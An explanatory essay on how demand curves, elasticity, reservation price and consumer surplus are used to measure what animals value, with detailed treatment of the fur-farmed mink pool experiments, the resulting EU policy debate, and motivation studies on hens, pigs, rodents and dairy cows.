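By 30 presses, demand has just become elastic and the pig's effort has passed its peak, even though the average slope between 1 and 30 presses is about −0.34, well within the inelastic range. A curve through the invented food figures, with the same Q₀ and k, has an α of about 0.0000077, a thirteenth of the value for contact. On this curve, the pig's effort for food peaks at roughly 376 presses. That is far beyond the largest press requirement in the example, so the estimate depends heavily on the model being right.

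Hursh and Roma intend α to capture how much an animal values a kind of reward, regardless of portion size. This is why the exponent contains Q₀C, the total work the animal would have to do to get its fill. Suppose a rat wants 200 food pellets a day and each delivery takes 10 presses. If a delivery contains one pellet, the rat needs 2,000 presses, but if it contains two, it needs only 1,000. As the number of presses per delivery rises, the rat with single pellets will cut back sooner, even though both rats value food equally. Hursh and colleagues tested this in 1988 with two groups of rats that earned their daily food at 1 to 360 presses per delivery, with one pellet per delivery for one group and two for the other. The two demand curves had different starting points and slopes, but the equation fitted both with the same α.

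A large α means that the animal is sensitive to price, so Hursh and Roma define a reward's "essential value" as inversely proportional to α. Because α also depends on k, researchers can compare it directly only between curves with the same k, and the formula for essential value corrects for this:

EV = 1 / (100 α k^1.5)

In monkeys that gave themselves three anesthetic drugs, essential value was 252 for ketamine, 212 for phencyclidine and 51 for dizocilpine. The faster drugs had higher values. Ketamine reached its peak visible effect in about 1 minute, phencyclidine in about 10 and dizocilpine in about 32. The values did not follow potency, since dizocilpine works at much lower doses than ketamine. Essential value thus reflects how soon a reward arrives as well as how good it is, which matters when comparing food with slower benefits such as recovery from an illness.

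Researchers still use the model widely, though Newman and Ferrario argue that its form and the usual ways of fitting it make studies hard to compare and results hard to reproduce. The model's predicted consumption also never reaches zero. It levels off at Q₀ divided by 10ᵏ, which implies that an animal will keep working for a small amount however much work each unit requires.

Demand curves can also explain some results of choice tests. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schwartz and colleagues first measured rats' demand for saccharin and heroin separately. When each reward required one press, the rats took about 50 saccharin rewards and 14 heroin infusions. When saccharin required 32 presses, they took about 6 saccharin rewards. Given a choice between the two at one press each, the rats chose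 saccharin about 70 per cent of the time. When saccharin required 32 presses and heroin still required one, they chose heroin about 70 per cent of the time, as the ratio of 14 infusions to 6 saccharin rewards would predict.

A choice test can therefore rank two rewards one way at one pair of prices and the opposite way at another. It isn't clear that the rats' preference had reversed, because at the higher price they were working harder for saccharin while getting less of it. More than 90 per cent of their presses were for saccharin. Kearns adds that separate demand curves predict choices less well when one reward can replace the other or makes it more valuable.

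### Open and closed economies

How hard an animal works for something also depends on whether it can get it elsewhere. In a closed economy, the animal gets the resource only by working for it in the test. In an open economy, it also gets some outside the test, usually without working for it. Andrews (2014), in *Body Weight as a Motivating Operation*, used an open economy. Six hens pecked a key for two seconds' access to wheat or puffed wheat in 40-minute sessions, and in the first experiment Andrews fed them afterwards to keep them at about 80 per cent of their free-feeding weight. The hens were hungry during the sessions, but this feeding made up for any food they didn't get by pecking.

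*An open-source device for measuring food intake and operant behavior* describes a test in a closed economy, where seven mice had to earn all their food by poking a device with their noses. Each pellet required more pokes than the last until a mouse stopped poking for 30 minutes, which reset the requirement to one poke. The mice kept their weight stable. They ate about as many pellets by day as by night but made more pokes for each one at night, when mice are normally active, so the time of a test can change how hard animals seem willing to work.

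Hursh and Roma report an experiment in which a rhesus monkey worked for food 12 hours a day, with the number of responses required ranging from 10 to 372. In one condition this was its only food, and in the other it could also get pellets for one response each after the work period. Access to the easier food made its demand during the work period more elastic, with an α 2.5 times as large. The monkey presumably liked the pellets just as much in both conditions, but in the second it could wait for the easier ones.

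Two resources should therefore be compared under the same kind of economy. If hens have to work for all their food in a test but always have litter in their home pen, their demand for food will look stronger than in a fair comparison. A closed economy is usually the better model for welfare questions about permanent deprivation, since a hen kept on a bare wire floor can't make up for missed dustbathing later.

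An alternative inside the test can have a similarly large effect. In *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022) let mice earn ten seconds of drinking plain water in one corner of a cage, and raised the number of nose pokes required by one a day. Another corner always offered a drink for a single poke. When that drink was bitter quinine solution, ten of the 12 mice were still working for the plain water at 64 pokes, and the slope of the demand curve was −0.23. When it was also plain water, no mouse made more than seven pokes for a drink in the first corner, and the slope was −0.79. With quinine as the alternative, the mice were working largely to avoid it.

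The same experiment shows that slopes can mislead if a reader treats them as a ranking of value. Almond milk had a slope of −1.62, much steeper than the −0.79 for water, although some mice made up to 18 pokes for the milk and none made more than seven for the water. From the start, the mice took little of the water that required more pokes, so consumption had less room to fall. The tests also covered different ranges of required pokes, and elasticity normally increases as the requirement rises.

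The slope also depends on whether demand is plotted against pokes or time. In the quinine test, a visit to the working corner, including drinking, lasted about 16 seconds when one poke was required and about 64 seconds when 64 were required. The number of pokes rose 64-fold, but the time rose only about fourfold. If the mice cared mainly about time, the slope would be roughly three times as steep as −0.23. An AI that took elasticities from published studies would therefore need to know what the animals gave up, such as effort or time, and what alternatives they had.

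### Session length, reward size and satiation

An animal that is willing to work for a reward can still run out of time. A pig that presses once a second can earn at most 120 rewards in an hour if each takes 30 presses, and only 60 if each reward also lasts 30 seconds. Once time is the limit, a further fall in consumption reflects the length of the session rather than how much the pig wants the reward. *Evaluating contributions of progressive ratio analysis to economic metrics of demand* explains that researchers therefore typically make sessions long enough that only the work required limits consumption. Experiments in closed economies often run for 23 hours a day.

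Results from short sessions can also be misleading if the animal fills up partway through. If the number of presses required for each pellet starts low and rises within the session, a rat may eat its fill early and then stop pressing, which looks like unwillingness to work harder for food. *Dynamic overrepresentation of accumbal cues in food- and opioid-seeking rats* describes a way to reduce this problem. In each 50-minute session, a pellet required 180 presses at first, and the requirement fell every ten minutes, to 90, 45, 15 and finally 5, so the rats faced the highest requirements while they were still hungry.

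Animals also get enough of some resources sooner than others. A rat soon fills up on food, but it may run in a wheel for much longer. If an animal can stay with a resource for as long as it likes, it can respond to having to work harder for each visit by visiting less often and staying longer. The number of visits then falls steeply, even though the animal gets nearly as much of the resource as before. Kahnau and colleagues avoided this by allowing ten seconds of drinking no matter how much work was required, in line with Kirkden and Pajor's advice to keep the size of the reward constant.

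But fixing the size of each reward can interrupt an activity before the animal has got much out of it. Patterson-Kane and colleagues report that sheep with a switch for the lights kept them on 82 per cent of the time, but earned far less light when each reward lasted only a limited period. Rabbits worked little for extra cage space that they could keep for only three minutes at a time, but this doesn't show how hard they would work for a cage that stayed large.

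## Which measure of demand to trust: the mink experiment

An experimenter who has drawn a sound demand curve for each of two resources still has to decide which resource matters more to the animal. The experimenter can compare them on at least four measures: elasticity, reservation price, total expenditure (price times quantity) and consumer surplus, which is the area under the demand curve and above the actual price.

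These numbers can conflict. Suppose a pig has to press a plate 1, 2, 4 or 8 times for each access to a good. It obtains good A 4 times a day regardless of the number of presses, and good B 40, 30, 20 and 10 times a day as that number rises.

| Measure | Good A | Good B |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0 | about −0.67 |
| Area under the curve, from 1 to 8 presses | 28 | 145 |
| Presses per day at the highest price | 32 | 80 |
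| Reservation price | 8 or more | 8 or more |

The elasticities are average slopes between the lowest and highest prices. The area for A is a rectangle, 4 accesses high and 7 presses wide. For B, joining the points with straight lines gives 35 + 50 + 60. A farmer who can afford only one of the two should provide A if judging by elasticity, but B if judging by area or expenditure. Reservation price doesn't help the farmer choose until someone tests higher prices. An AI that stored one number per resource would rank A and B by whichever measure its designers had picked.

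Testing at higher prices could also reverse the ranking by area. If the pig kept obtaining A 4 times a day up to 100 presses and then stopped, but gave up B at 12, the area above a price of 1 would be 396 for A and about 165 for B. The original test would have missed most of A's value because it stopped at too low a price.

### Slopes against areas

In 1990, Dawkins chose elasticity as a guide to which deprivations cause suffering. One advantage is that it has no units. A hen may feed dozens of times a day and visit a nest once, so counting visits would make the nest seem unimportant. An experimenter can still compare the percentage by which each activity falls when access takes more effort.

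One of the commentaries published with Dawkins's paper was *The case for and difficulties in using "demand areas"*, by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990). The case for areas is standard welfare economics. Suppose an animal would press 50 times for its first visit of the day to a resource, 30 times for a second and 10 times for a third, and the experimenter requires 10 presses for each. It makes three visits for 30 presses, when it would have been willing to make 90. The difference of 60 is its surplus, which is what it loses, measured in presses, if the experimenter takes the resource away. Elasticity instead describes how the number of visits changes when the number of presses required changes.

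Dawkins objected that areas can exaggerate the value of anything an animal uses a lot when the price is low, compared with something that satisfies it quickly. For example, 75 of good B's area of 145 comes from visits that the pig gave up before the price reached 8. An economist would answer that those visits were still worth something to the pig, and that the area already counts them at the low prices the pig accepted.

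The argument resumed in *Animal Behaviour* in 1997. In *Demand curves and welfare*, Alasdair Houston, a theoretical biologist, criticised the reliance on elasticity and favoured consumer surplus as a measure of what an animal gets from a resource. Dawkins replied in *Suffering, demand curves and welfare*, and Houston answered in *Demand curves, deprivation and welfare*. In 2003, Kirkden, Edwards and Broom compared the two as measures of motivation in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, and also favoured consumer surplus.

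Houston and Kirkden's side seems right about how to measure what an animal loses by going without a resource. A pig whose demand for good A has zero elasticity between 1 and 8 presses might still abandon it altogether at 9. But the slope is easier to measure, and it is still informative about what the animal will protect when life gets harder. To measure the whole area under the demand curve, an experimenter has to require more presses until the animal gives up, which may be unacceptable when the resource is food. The area is also an exact measure of loss only if working for the resource doesn't change how much the animal values its remaining time and energy, which is doubtful once the work takes up most of its day.

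### A price on the door

Reservation price avoids the distortion that longer visits cause when an animal pays only to enter, because the experimenter needs to know only whether the animal opened the door. Plotting time instead of visits doesn't fully remove that distortion. The zoologists Cooper and Mason explain in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals*, a conference paper from 2000, that animals also use a resource more intensively after paying more to reach it, which a curve based on time leaves out.

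The reservation price also suits resources that an animal can't usefully have in larger or smaller amounts, such as a nest box. People rarely buy a second house because houses have become cheaper, so the price they will pay for the first is a better guide to its value than the slope of a demand curve. But a reservation price covers only a single access, so an animal that will push a heavy door once a week gets the same score as one that will push it every hour. When access takes physical effort, the animal's strength also limits how high the score can go.

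### Sixteen mink and seven compartments

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, applied all four measures to one set of animals. American mink are predators that hunt on land and in water. On fur farms, they live in wire cages about 90 centimetres long with a nest box, food and drinking water. Opponents of fur farming said that these conditions frustrated the mink, while defenders pointed to the animals' good health and breeding success. The defenders' evidence addressed Dawkins's question about health, but the experiment addressed her question about what animals want.

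The researchers' draft of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes the set-up. Eight males and eight females lived alone, each in a farm cage connected to seven compartments of similar size:

- a pool measuring 1.5 by 0.5 metres, with 20 centimetres of water
- a raised platform at the top of a two-metre vertical tunnel
- novel objects, such as packaging or traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily
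- a second nest site, made from a box of hay
- toys to chew and handle, such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing at all, to show how much the mink would pay for extra space alone

The mink entered each compartment through a one-way door, which the researchers weighted with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 kilograms for seven days at a time. The heaviest weight was more than a typical female's body weight. This was a closed economy, so a mink could swim only by pushing through a door. Food was freely available in the home cage. Equipment recorded every visit.

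The pool ranked first on all four measures, with the most total effort spent on it, the highest reservation price, the largest consumer surplus and the least elastic demand. The mink had grown up in ordinary farm conditions and came from stock that farmers had bred in captivity for more than seventy generations.

Agreement among the four measures is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate experiments would be, because all four come from the same record of visits. Two of them, average reservation price and one version of consumer surplus, are nearly equivalent. Mason and colleagues calculated that version of consumer surplus by plotting each price against the number of mink willing to work for the resource at that price, then taking the area under the curve. This area is the sum of the individual reservation prices, so the resource with the highest average reservation price must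 also have the largest area. Elasticity could more easily have ranked the resources differently.

Elasticity is also awkward to calculate here because the calculation uses the logarithm of the weight on the door, and zero has no logarithm. Even an unweighted door takes some effort to push open. If that effort were equivalent to 50 grams, the heaviest door would take 26 times as much effort as the lightest, and a halving of visits to a resource would give an average elasticity of −0.21. If it were equivalent to 100 grams, the same visits would give −0.27. In a summary of the wider four-year project, Mason and colleagues report good agreement between their measures but note that the baseline effort needed to reach a resource influenced its elasticity.

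The weights were a more serious problem. Most of the mink could open the heaviest door and did so for several resources, which made it hard to distinguish the reservation prices for the pool, the platform, the second nest and the novel objects. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with another 16 mink and doors weighing up to 3 kilograms. They also moved the food into its own compartment so that they could use the mink's willingness to work for it as a benchmark for the other resources.

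Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, though they wrongly attribute the 3-kilogram doors to the 2001 paper. The highest weight a mink would push averaged 2,062 grams for food, 2,000 grams for the pool, 1,312 grams for the tunnel and 1,281 grams for the toys. The pool and the food did not differ significantly. These results are more informative than those from the first group because the doors were heavy enough to stop the mink. Limited strength may still have narrowed the gap between food and pool, since a mink that pushed the heaviest door it could open for both would score the same for each, however hungry it was.

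### A day without the pool

Mason and colleagues also looked for signs of stress that did not depend on the doors. They took seven males and seven females from the first experiment and blocked access to one resource at a time for 24 hours. They tested the pool, the second nest, the empty compartment and food, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the animals' urine. Nielsen and colleagues give the rises from the published paper as about 50 per cent without food and 34 per cent without the pool. Cortisol did not rise when the mink lost the second nest or the empty compartment. (Wong, in *How to Keep Mink Happy*, a news report for *Scientific American*, gives the 50 per cent figure for the pool, apparently by mistake.)

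The researchers concluded that the mink reacted to losing the pool much as they did to losing food, but the data don't support so strong a claim. In the draft, the test of the difference between the two rises gives *t* = 2.47 and *p* > 0.05. With 14 animals, a *t* of 2.47 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.03, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Even if a correct test found no significant difference, the group would be too small to rule out a large one. The comparison with the nest and the empty compartment is more useful, because it suggests that losing the pool was worse than merely finding a door shut.

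Cortisol is also hard to interpret because it helps release energy for activity. The mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool were also those whose activity increased most. Frustration may have made them more active, but their cortisol levels alone aren't enough to establish that.

### Can a mink miss what it has never had?

Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *To swim or not to swim*, reviewed this experiment and those that followed it. Fur industry associations paid for the research programme behind the review. One of the eight reviewers, Jonathan Cooper, had helped to run the mink experiment. The reviewers accepted that most mink will work hard for water to swim in, but concluded that swimming is probably not an innate need. They thought that a pool creates the motivation to use it, much as a running wheel does for rodents.

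Vinke and colleagues followed Jensen and Toates in defining a need as a behaviour that an animal has to perform whatever its surroundings, even when its bodily requirements are met. Hens are the standard comparison. A hen on a bare floor will make dustbathing movements without any dust, and a hen that has gone without dust for some time bathes more when she gets it back. Vinke and colleagues found no report of mink making swimming movements on dry land. In one experiment, mink did not swim more than usual after a period without swimming water.

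The reviewers' other main evidence came from mink that had never had a pool. If these mink missed swimming, one might expect them to show more stereotypies than mink with pools. Stereotypies are repetitive movements, such as pacing, that captive animals often develop in poor conditions. Several experiments found no such difference. In one, with 56 young females, Vinke's team also measured how restless the mink became after a signal that a treat was coming, because deprived animals tend to react more strongly to rewards. Mink with and without pools reacted alike.

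These results are inconclusive. The reviewers acknowledge that some samples were too small to detect a difference and that most experiments used adults, whose stereotypies may already have been established. Later results are also less favourable to their conclusion. Nielsen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ahola's team in which mink that had a pool from about ten weeks of age spent 10 per cent of their active time on stereotypies, compared with 29 per cent for mink raised without one. Another team found fewer stereotypies in mink with water.

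The effect of taking water away is clearer. In an experiment by Vinke and Spruijt, mink that had grown up with a small bowl of water and then lost it for four months showed more stereotypies and fur-chewing than mink that had never had one. It seems a mink can be worse off for having known open water and lost it. But an animal can also benefit from something it doesn't miss. Young mink with access to a pool play more, and the mink in the weighted-door tests came to value the pool highly after first meeting it during the research. A preference test on mink that knew only farm cages would not have shown this. Yet on Dawkins's definition, if mink don't miss a pool they have never had, a farmer could keep them from wanting one by never letting them find out about pools, and their welfare would be no worse for it.

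Vinke and colleagues raise two further objections to the cortisol result. The first is that a suddenly blocked door may frustrate mink whatever is behind it. Cortisol didn't change in Mason's experiment when mink were shut out of the nest or the empty compartment, which counts against this objection, at least in that experiment. The second is that mink like to drink from a pool, so those that lost it may have drunk less, and thirst can raise cortisol. Nobody reported how much they drank. But thirst can't easily explain why the mink worked to reach the pool, because they still did so in a further test when they had water in a bowl that they didn't have to work for.

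Attempts to repeat the hormone result have had mixed success. Korhonen's team found raised stress hormones after blocking access to water, with the strongest response in the second week. Warburton and Mason found that mink scrabbled to get back to a blocked pool but showed no significant hormonal response. The evidence that mink want a pool once they are familiar with it is therefore considerably better than the evidence about how losing it affects their hormones.

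Mink also differ widely in how much they use water, which an average doesn't show. All 16 animals in the 2001 experiment used the pool, but in another study 14 of 40 mink never entered the water. Hansen and Jeppesen filmed 11 mink for 24 hours and counted between 0 and 177 swims per animal. For some mink, water can be an obstacle. When the only way to their food led through a pool, mink took longer to reach the food and crossed less often. A pool is therefore a better addition to a cage if the mink can walk around it.

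### Would a running wheel do instead?

A running wheel is cheaper and cleaner than a pool, and might serve mink just as well if they wanted only exercise. Hansen and Jensen tested this in 2006 by having mink press a lever to get two minutes with either a wheel or a box of water 28 centimetres deep. Because the time was fixed, the mink could not stay longer when access took more work, as Mason's mink could. The elasticity of demand was about the same for both resources, and the mink valued both more than an empty box.

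To find out whether the wheel and water could replace each other, the researchers made one free and made the other harder to get. If they were substitutes, mink should have run more as water became harder to get, just as people drink more tea when coffee prices rise. The mink did not run more, nor did they use free water more when the wheel became harder to get. They ran during their normal active periods but used the water mostly in the morning, when the researchers refilled it and fed them. Vinke and colleagues suggest that the wheel satisfies a motivation to move, while water attracts mink mainly as a place to explore and look for food.

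The mink's demand curves for the wheel and the pool had similar slopes, but the mink obtained more time with the wheel. The two resources were therefore equally important by elasticity, but the wheel was worth more by consumer surplus, because the higher of two curves with the same slope has more area under it. Neither result would justify replacing the pool with a wheel, because a mink that wants both still lacks something when it has only one.

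### What Europe made of the evidence

Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017) note in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* that demand tests consistently show that mink put a high value on swimming water, while other studies suggest otherwise. They add that lawmakers are more likely to require pools if people regard swimming as essential. When the mink experiment first appeared, Michael Mendl of the University of Bristol argued that housing decisions should be based on this kind of evidence, though he expected politics and economics to influence them.

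In 2023, more than 1.5 million people signed Fur Free Europe, a citizens' initiative to ban fur farming and the sale of farmed fur in the EU. In response, the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority for a scientific opinion, which Nielsen and colleagues wrote and the authority published in July 2025. They accept that mink value open water and will work hard to reach it, and that a running wheel is no substitute for it. They don't decide whether swimming and head-dipping are specific needs or ways of exploring, but think exploration and mental stimulation matter more than swimming as exercise.

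The opinion's practical conclusion depends less on the word "need". Nielsen and colleagues link the lack of open water to restricted movement and to too little exploration, play and stimulation, and they find that current cages have no room for open water. They conclude that farmers using these cages could neither prevent nor substantially reduce most of the serious welfare problems identified across the five species. Adding a pool to the current cages is therefore not a realistic option, and the choice is between a different housing system and no fur farming.

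The Commission has been slow to make that choice. It promised in *Follow-up to the successful ECI 'Fur Free Europe'* (2025) to decide what to do next by March 2026. Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau pour faire interdire les élevages* (2026) reported in late September that the Commission had still made no announcement and that members of the European Parliament were pressing for a ban. According to a Politico story cited in Fur Free Alliance's *Commissioner Várhelyi fails to attend Fur Free Europe meeting after Ombudsman inquiry*, the commissioner responsible wanted welfare standards, while others in the Commission preferred a full ban. Apelblat's *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* (2026) reports that disease experts have called for a ban for a reason unrelated to what mink want, which is that viruses can spread on fur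 farms and pass to people.

National governments have moved faster. Bulgaria's parliament voted in November 2026 to ban fur farming, with all 173 participating members in favour, though the law still awaited promulgation when *Bulgaria Votes to Ban Fur Farming* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) was published. Denmark, once the world's largest producer of mink fur, has decided to close its remaining mink farms. *Once the world’s leading producer, Denmark will end mink fur farming*, by the campaign group Species Unite, links this decision to the EU's 2025 listing of the American mink as an invasive species, which bars people from breeding or keeping it. Such listings are meant to protect native wildlife, so the rule that may do most to end mink farming in Europe does not depend on how hard mink will work for access to swimming water.

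## What animals have worked for

Most demand experiments are smaller than the one on mink. Typically, a few animals work for a single resource, and researchers compare this effort with how hard the animals work for food. Hens have worked as hard for a nest as they did for food after 20 hours without eating. The comparison depends on how hungry the animals are, which explains some of the differences between studies' results.

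### Hens: nests, perches and litter

The 20-hour figure comes from a 1987 experiment by Duncan and Kite, which Patterson-Kane and colleagues include in their review. In *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, Cooper and Appleby (2003) found that a nest matters most to a hen for a short part of the day, just before she lays. They trained 12 hens to push against a locked door that opened after a set amount of work. The door led to a pen with an enclosed nest box and, in the other direction, back to a home pen with food, water, litter and a perch. The hens pushed harder for the nest as laying approached. Forty minutes before laying, they worked about as hard to reach the nest as they did to get home after four hours' confinement, and at 20 minutes they worked harder still. Cooper and Appleby treat the work done to get home as a measure of hunger, although the hens may also have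 wanted the other things there.

Ducks will work for a particular kind of nest. In *Pekin ducks are motivated to lay in their preferred nest substrate*, ducks could always enter a nest with their least preferred material without effort, while the door to the nest with their preferred material became heavier, up to 120 per cent of the duck's body weight. Their effort therefore measured how strongly they preferred one nest to the other, rather than how much they wanted a nest at all.

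Olsson and Keeling (2002), in *The push-door for measuring motivation in hens*, tested how hard hens would push to reach a perch. They first found the heaviest door that each of seven hens would open for food when hungry. Then, when the lights went out, they set the door at 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of that hen's maximum, with either a perch behind it or a sham perch that a solid board made useless for roosting. Six of the seven hens opened a weighted door for the real perch, and the median hen managed 75 per cent of her maximum. Only one opened a weighted door for the sham, so the hens weren't just trying to reach the other side.

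Litter has produced more confusing results. Dawkins found little sign that hens treat it as a necessity, while hens in another laboratory worked as readily for peat as for food. De Jong, Wolthuis-Fillerup and van Reenen (2007), in *Strength of preference for dustbathing and foraging substrates in laying hens*, found a likely reason for some of the disagreement. Twelve hens from battery cages could push through weighted doors into pens floored with peat, sand, wood shavings or bare wire. When all visits were counted, the hens valued the four pens about equally, and 11 of them worked to enter the wire pen. The pens differed more when the researchers looked at dustbathing. Nine hens dustbathed after working for peat, three after working for shavings, two after working for sand and none on wire. The hens also pushed heavier doors to dustbathe in peat than in sand or shavings. The value of litter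 depended on the material and on what the hen wanted to do with it.

It is less clear that hens suffer without litter. In Widowski and Duncan's *Working for a dustbath* (2000), ten hens pushed an average of 860 grams for peat when they had been living without litter and 683 grams when they had been living with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and three hens pushed more when they had been living with litter. Widowski and Duncan suggest that dustbathing may be a pleasure hens take when they get the chance, rather than a need that builds up until it hurts.

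Wichman and Keeling (2008), in *Hens are motivated to dustbathe in peat*, tested 28 hens with different histories. Hens raised without peat pushed doors as heavy as those pushed by hens that had always had it. The researchers concluded that the dustbathing movements hens make on a bare floor do not satisfy them. That may be right, but every hen had been in the peat before she reached the heavier doors, so the experiment is better evidence that hens want peat once they have tried it than that they missed it before.

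Hens also work to go outside. Cartoni Mancinelli, Chiattelli and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the motivation of laying hens to outdoor space access*, found that nine hens pushed about as much weight on average for a grassy outdoor area as for feed. No hen reached the feed once the door weighed 650 grams, but some still went outside at 750 grams. Feed was a weak benchmark because the hens received enough every evening to maintain themselves and lay eggs. They also took the feed test first, so they had more practice with heavy doors before the outdoor test. All nine lived in one pen, and the result needs repeating.

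Broiler breeders on restricted rations showed only a weak preference for the place where they had received extra food, but *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour* (2014) cites experiments in which such birds were 3.6 times as motivated to obtain food as unrestricted birds that had gone 72 hours without it. Those experiments counted pecks, and hungry birds peck more anyway, so having to peck may not have deterred them much. The 2014 experiment instead had birds walk through water, which hens dislike, and they crossed it to forage in wood shavings that contained no food.

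### Pigs: straw and hunger

How much sows want straw to build a nest depends on how close they are to giving birth and how hungry they are. In *Straw and food as reinforcers for prepartal sows*, Arey (1992) let seven sows work to enter an area with straw or a control area. Two days before giving birth, they entered the straw area about 20 times and the control area about four times. The day before, they entered the straw area 37 times, and all seven built nests and gave birth there. Arey concluded that straw was then nearly as important to them as food.

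Hutson (1988), in *Do sows need straw for nest-building?*, found no interest in straw among six sows, but two were not pregnant and the other four were only about ten weeks into a roughly sixteen-week pregnancy. *A comparison of operant responding by farrowing sows* (Hutson, 1992) tested sows around the time of birth. These sows were on restricted rations and worked so much harder for food that their work for nesting material looked negligible. Hutson argued that any frustration over nest-building is insignificant compared with the frustration of constant hunger.

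Patterson-Kane and colleagues report that pigs on commercial rations, which are about 60 per cent of what they would eat freely, work very hard for more food. Adding oat hulls to the diet reduced this work, but adding straw did not. Hungry sows' preference for food over straw doesn't make straw unimportant, and a farmer could provide both.

Straw may also be a poor choice of rooting material. In experiments by Pedersen's team, pigs were more motivated to reach peat and branches than to reach straw. They used straw less when the researchers tested them alone.

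### Rats and mice: nests, burrows and company

Rodents reliably work for hiding places and nesting material. Patterson-Kane and colleagues describe an experiment by Manser's team in which rats lifted heavier doors to reach a nest box than to reach nesting material, and the lightest doors to reach an empty cage. Mice usually avoid grid floors, but when given a choice, they entered a cage with a grid floor and nesting material rather than one with a solid floor and a nest box.

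Mice will work to burrow in peat or sand, but it isn't clear whether rodents want to dig or to have a burrow. Dawkins cites an experiment by Wiedenmayer in which gerbils dug less if they had ready-made tunnels, which suggests that they care more about having a tunnel than about digging. But deermice have worked just to dig sand out of a tube, so the answer may differ between species.

Company can matter more to an animal than space or objects. In a 2002 experiment, Patterson-Kane and colleagues had female rats press a lever to enter different cages. The rats worked harder to join familiar females than for a larger cage or new objects, and they worked no harder for the objects than for a standard cage. Adding toys may therefore be the wrong way to improve a lone rat's cage. In another laboratory, tufted capuchin monkeys chose company as persistently as food after going without each for similar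 periods.

Such results are a problem for the method because most experimenters test animals alone. One solution is the automated cage that Kahnau and colleagues used for their drinking experiment. Twelve mice lived together in a home cage and could enter the test cage whenever they chose, one at a time, through a gate that read the chip under each mouse's skin. The mice made up to 22 nose pokes for apple juice, and as many for water when the alternative was slightly acidic.

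Many species work for food they could get without working. In a study by Kahnau and colleagues, mice made up to seven pokes for water they could get elsewhere with one poke. The researchers suggest this was partly because laboratory mice have little else to do. Seven pokes could then serve as a baseline, and only work beyond it would count as evidence that the mice wanted a particular drink. The experiment tested drinks, not housing, and illness and death had reduced the group to seven mice by the end, but the same cage could be used to test housing without isolating any mice.

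### Cows: pasture, brushes and calves

Fewer than 5 per cent of the roughly ten million lactating cows in the United States can go out to pasture in the grazing season. Von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017), in *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, measured how hard cows would work to get there. They trained 22 cows to push open a weighted gate and added 7 kilograms to it each day until the cows stopped opening it. The cows pushed an average of 36.9 kilograms for fresh feed after milking, when they are keenest to eat, and 31.2 kilograms for pasture. Hunger can't easily explain the second figure, because the cows could eat the same feed freely indoors during the pasture test. They pushed harder for pasture in the evening than in the morning, which fits earlier findings that cows prefer to be out at night.

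The difference between feed and pasture was not statistically significant, but the paper's title slightly overstates this result. The reported test is compatible with anything from a slight advantage for pasture to an advantage for feed of about 13 kilograms. The study does show that these cows value pasture highly. Results from choice tests vary much more. According to *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior*, a 2020 review, cows have spent between 8 and 72 per cent of their available time on pasture, depending on the study. The cows at the bottom of that range had grown up indoors.

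Cows value some indoor equipment too. In *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate*, McConnachie, Smid and colleagues (2018) found that ten cows pushed about as much weight to reach a mechanical brush as to reach fresh feed, and less to reach an empty space.

Most dairy farms remove the calf within hours of birth, partly in the belief that this prevents a bond from forming. *Effect of cow-calf contact on cow motivation to reunite with their calf* (Wenker, Bokkers and colleagues, 2020) compared how much weight cows in three groups would push on a gate to rejoin their calves, with 31 cows in the analysis. Cows that spent the nights with their calves and suckled them pushed an average of 45.8 kilograms. Cows that spent the nights with their calves but wore a net over the udder pushed 24.3 kilograms, and cows separated from their calves within two hours of birth pushed 21.6. Seven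 of the ten separated cows opened the gate, though Wenker and colleagues had expected them to show little or no interest. These weights can't be compared with those for pasture, because the researchers installed the gates differently.

A Danish team tested older pairs in *Dairy cows' motivation to nurse their calves* (Jensen, Bateson and colleagues, 2024). They expected that gradually reducing the time cows spent with their calves would weaken the cows' motivation to nurse, but it strengthened it. By eight to ten weeks after birth, cows whose contact had fallen from 23 hours a day to a half and then a quarter of that pushed a gate with a resistance equivalent to roughly 86 kilograms. Cows that still had 23 hours a day pushed about 41 kilograms, only slightly more than the 38 or so pushed by cows separated from their calves since soon after birth. Half of the separated cows never passed the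 training, so those that took the test were probably the more motivated ones.

Jensen and colleagues point out that the cows with reduced contact had not nursed for at least 11 hours before each test, while those with full contact had been apart from their calves for only one hour. A cow that has just spent all night with her calf has little reason to force open a heavy gate to see it again. The 41 kilograms that full-contact cows pushed therefore measure how much they valued one more visit, not how much they would lose if the calf were taken away permanently.

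### Things animals hardly worked for

Animals sometimes don't work for things people would expect them to want. Fully feathered hens don't peck for heat even at −5 °C, according to Patterson-Kane and colleagues, and sheep work for heat lamps only after shearing.

Turkeys on farms spend most of their lives standing on litter mixed with their own droppings. Monckton, van Staaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, predicted that the birds would work hardest for fresh wood shavings. They kept 24 turkeys in six pens, where the birds had to push a door weighted with up to 40 per cent of their body weight to reach feed or one of four floors. All 24 pushed the heaviest door for feed. Ten pushed it for soiled shavings, nine for a bare rubber mat, five for soiled shavings treated to reduce ammonia and only four for fresh shavings.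 The turkeys spent similar amounts of time on all four floors.

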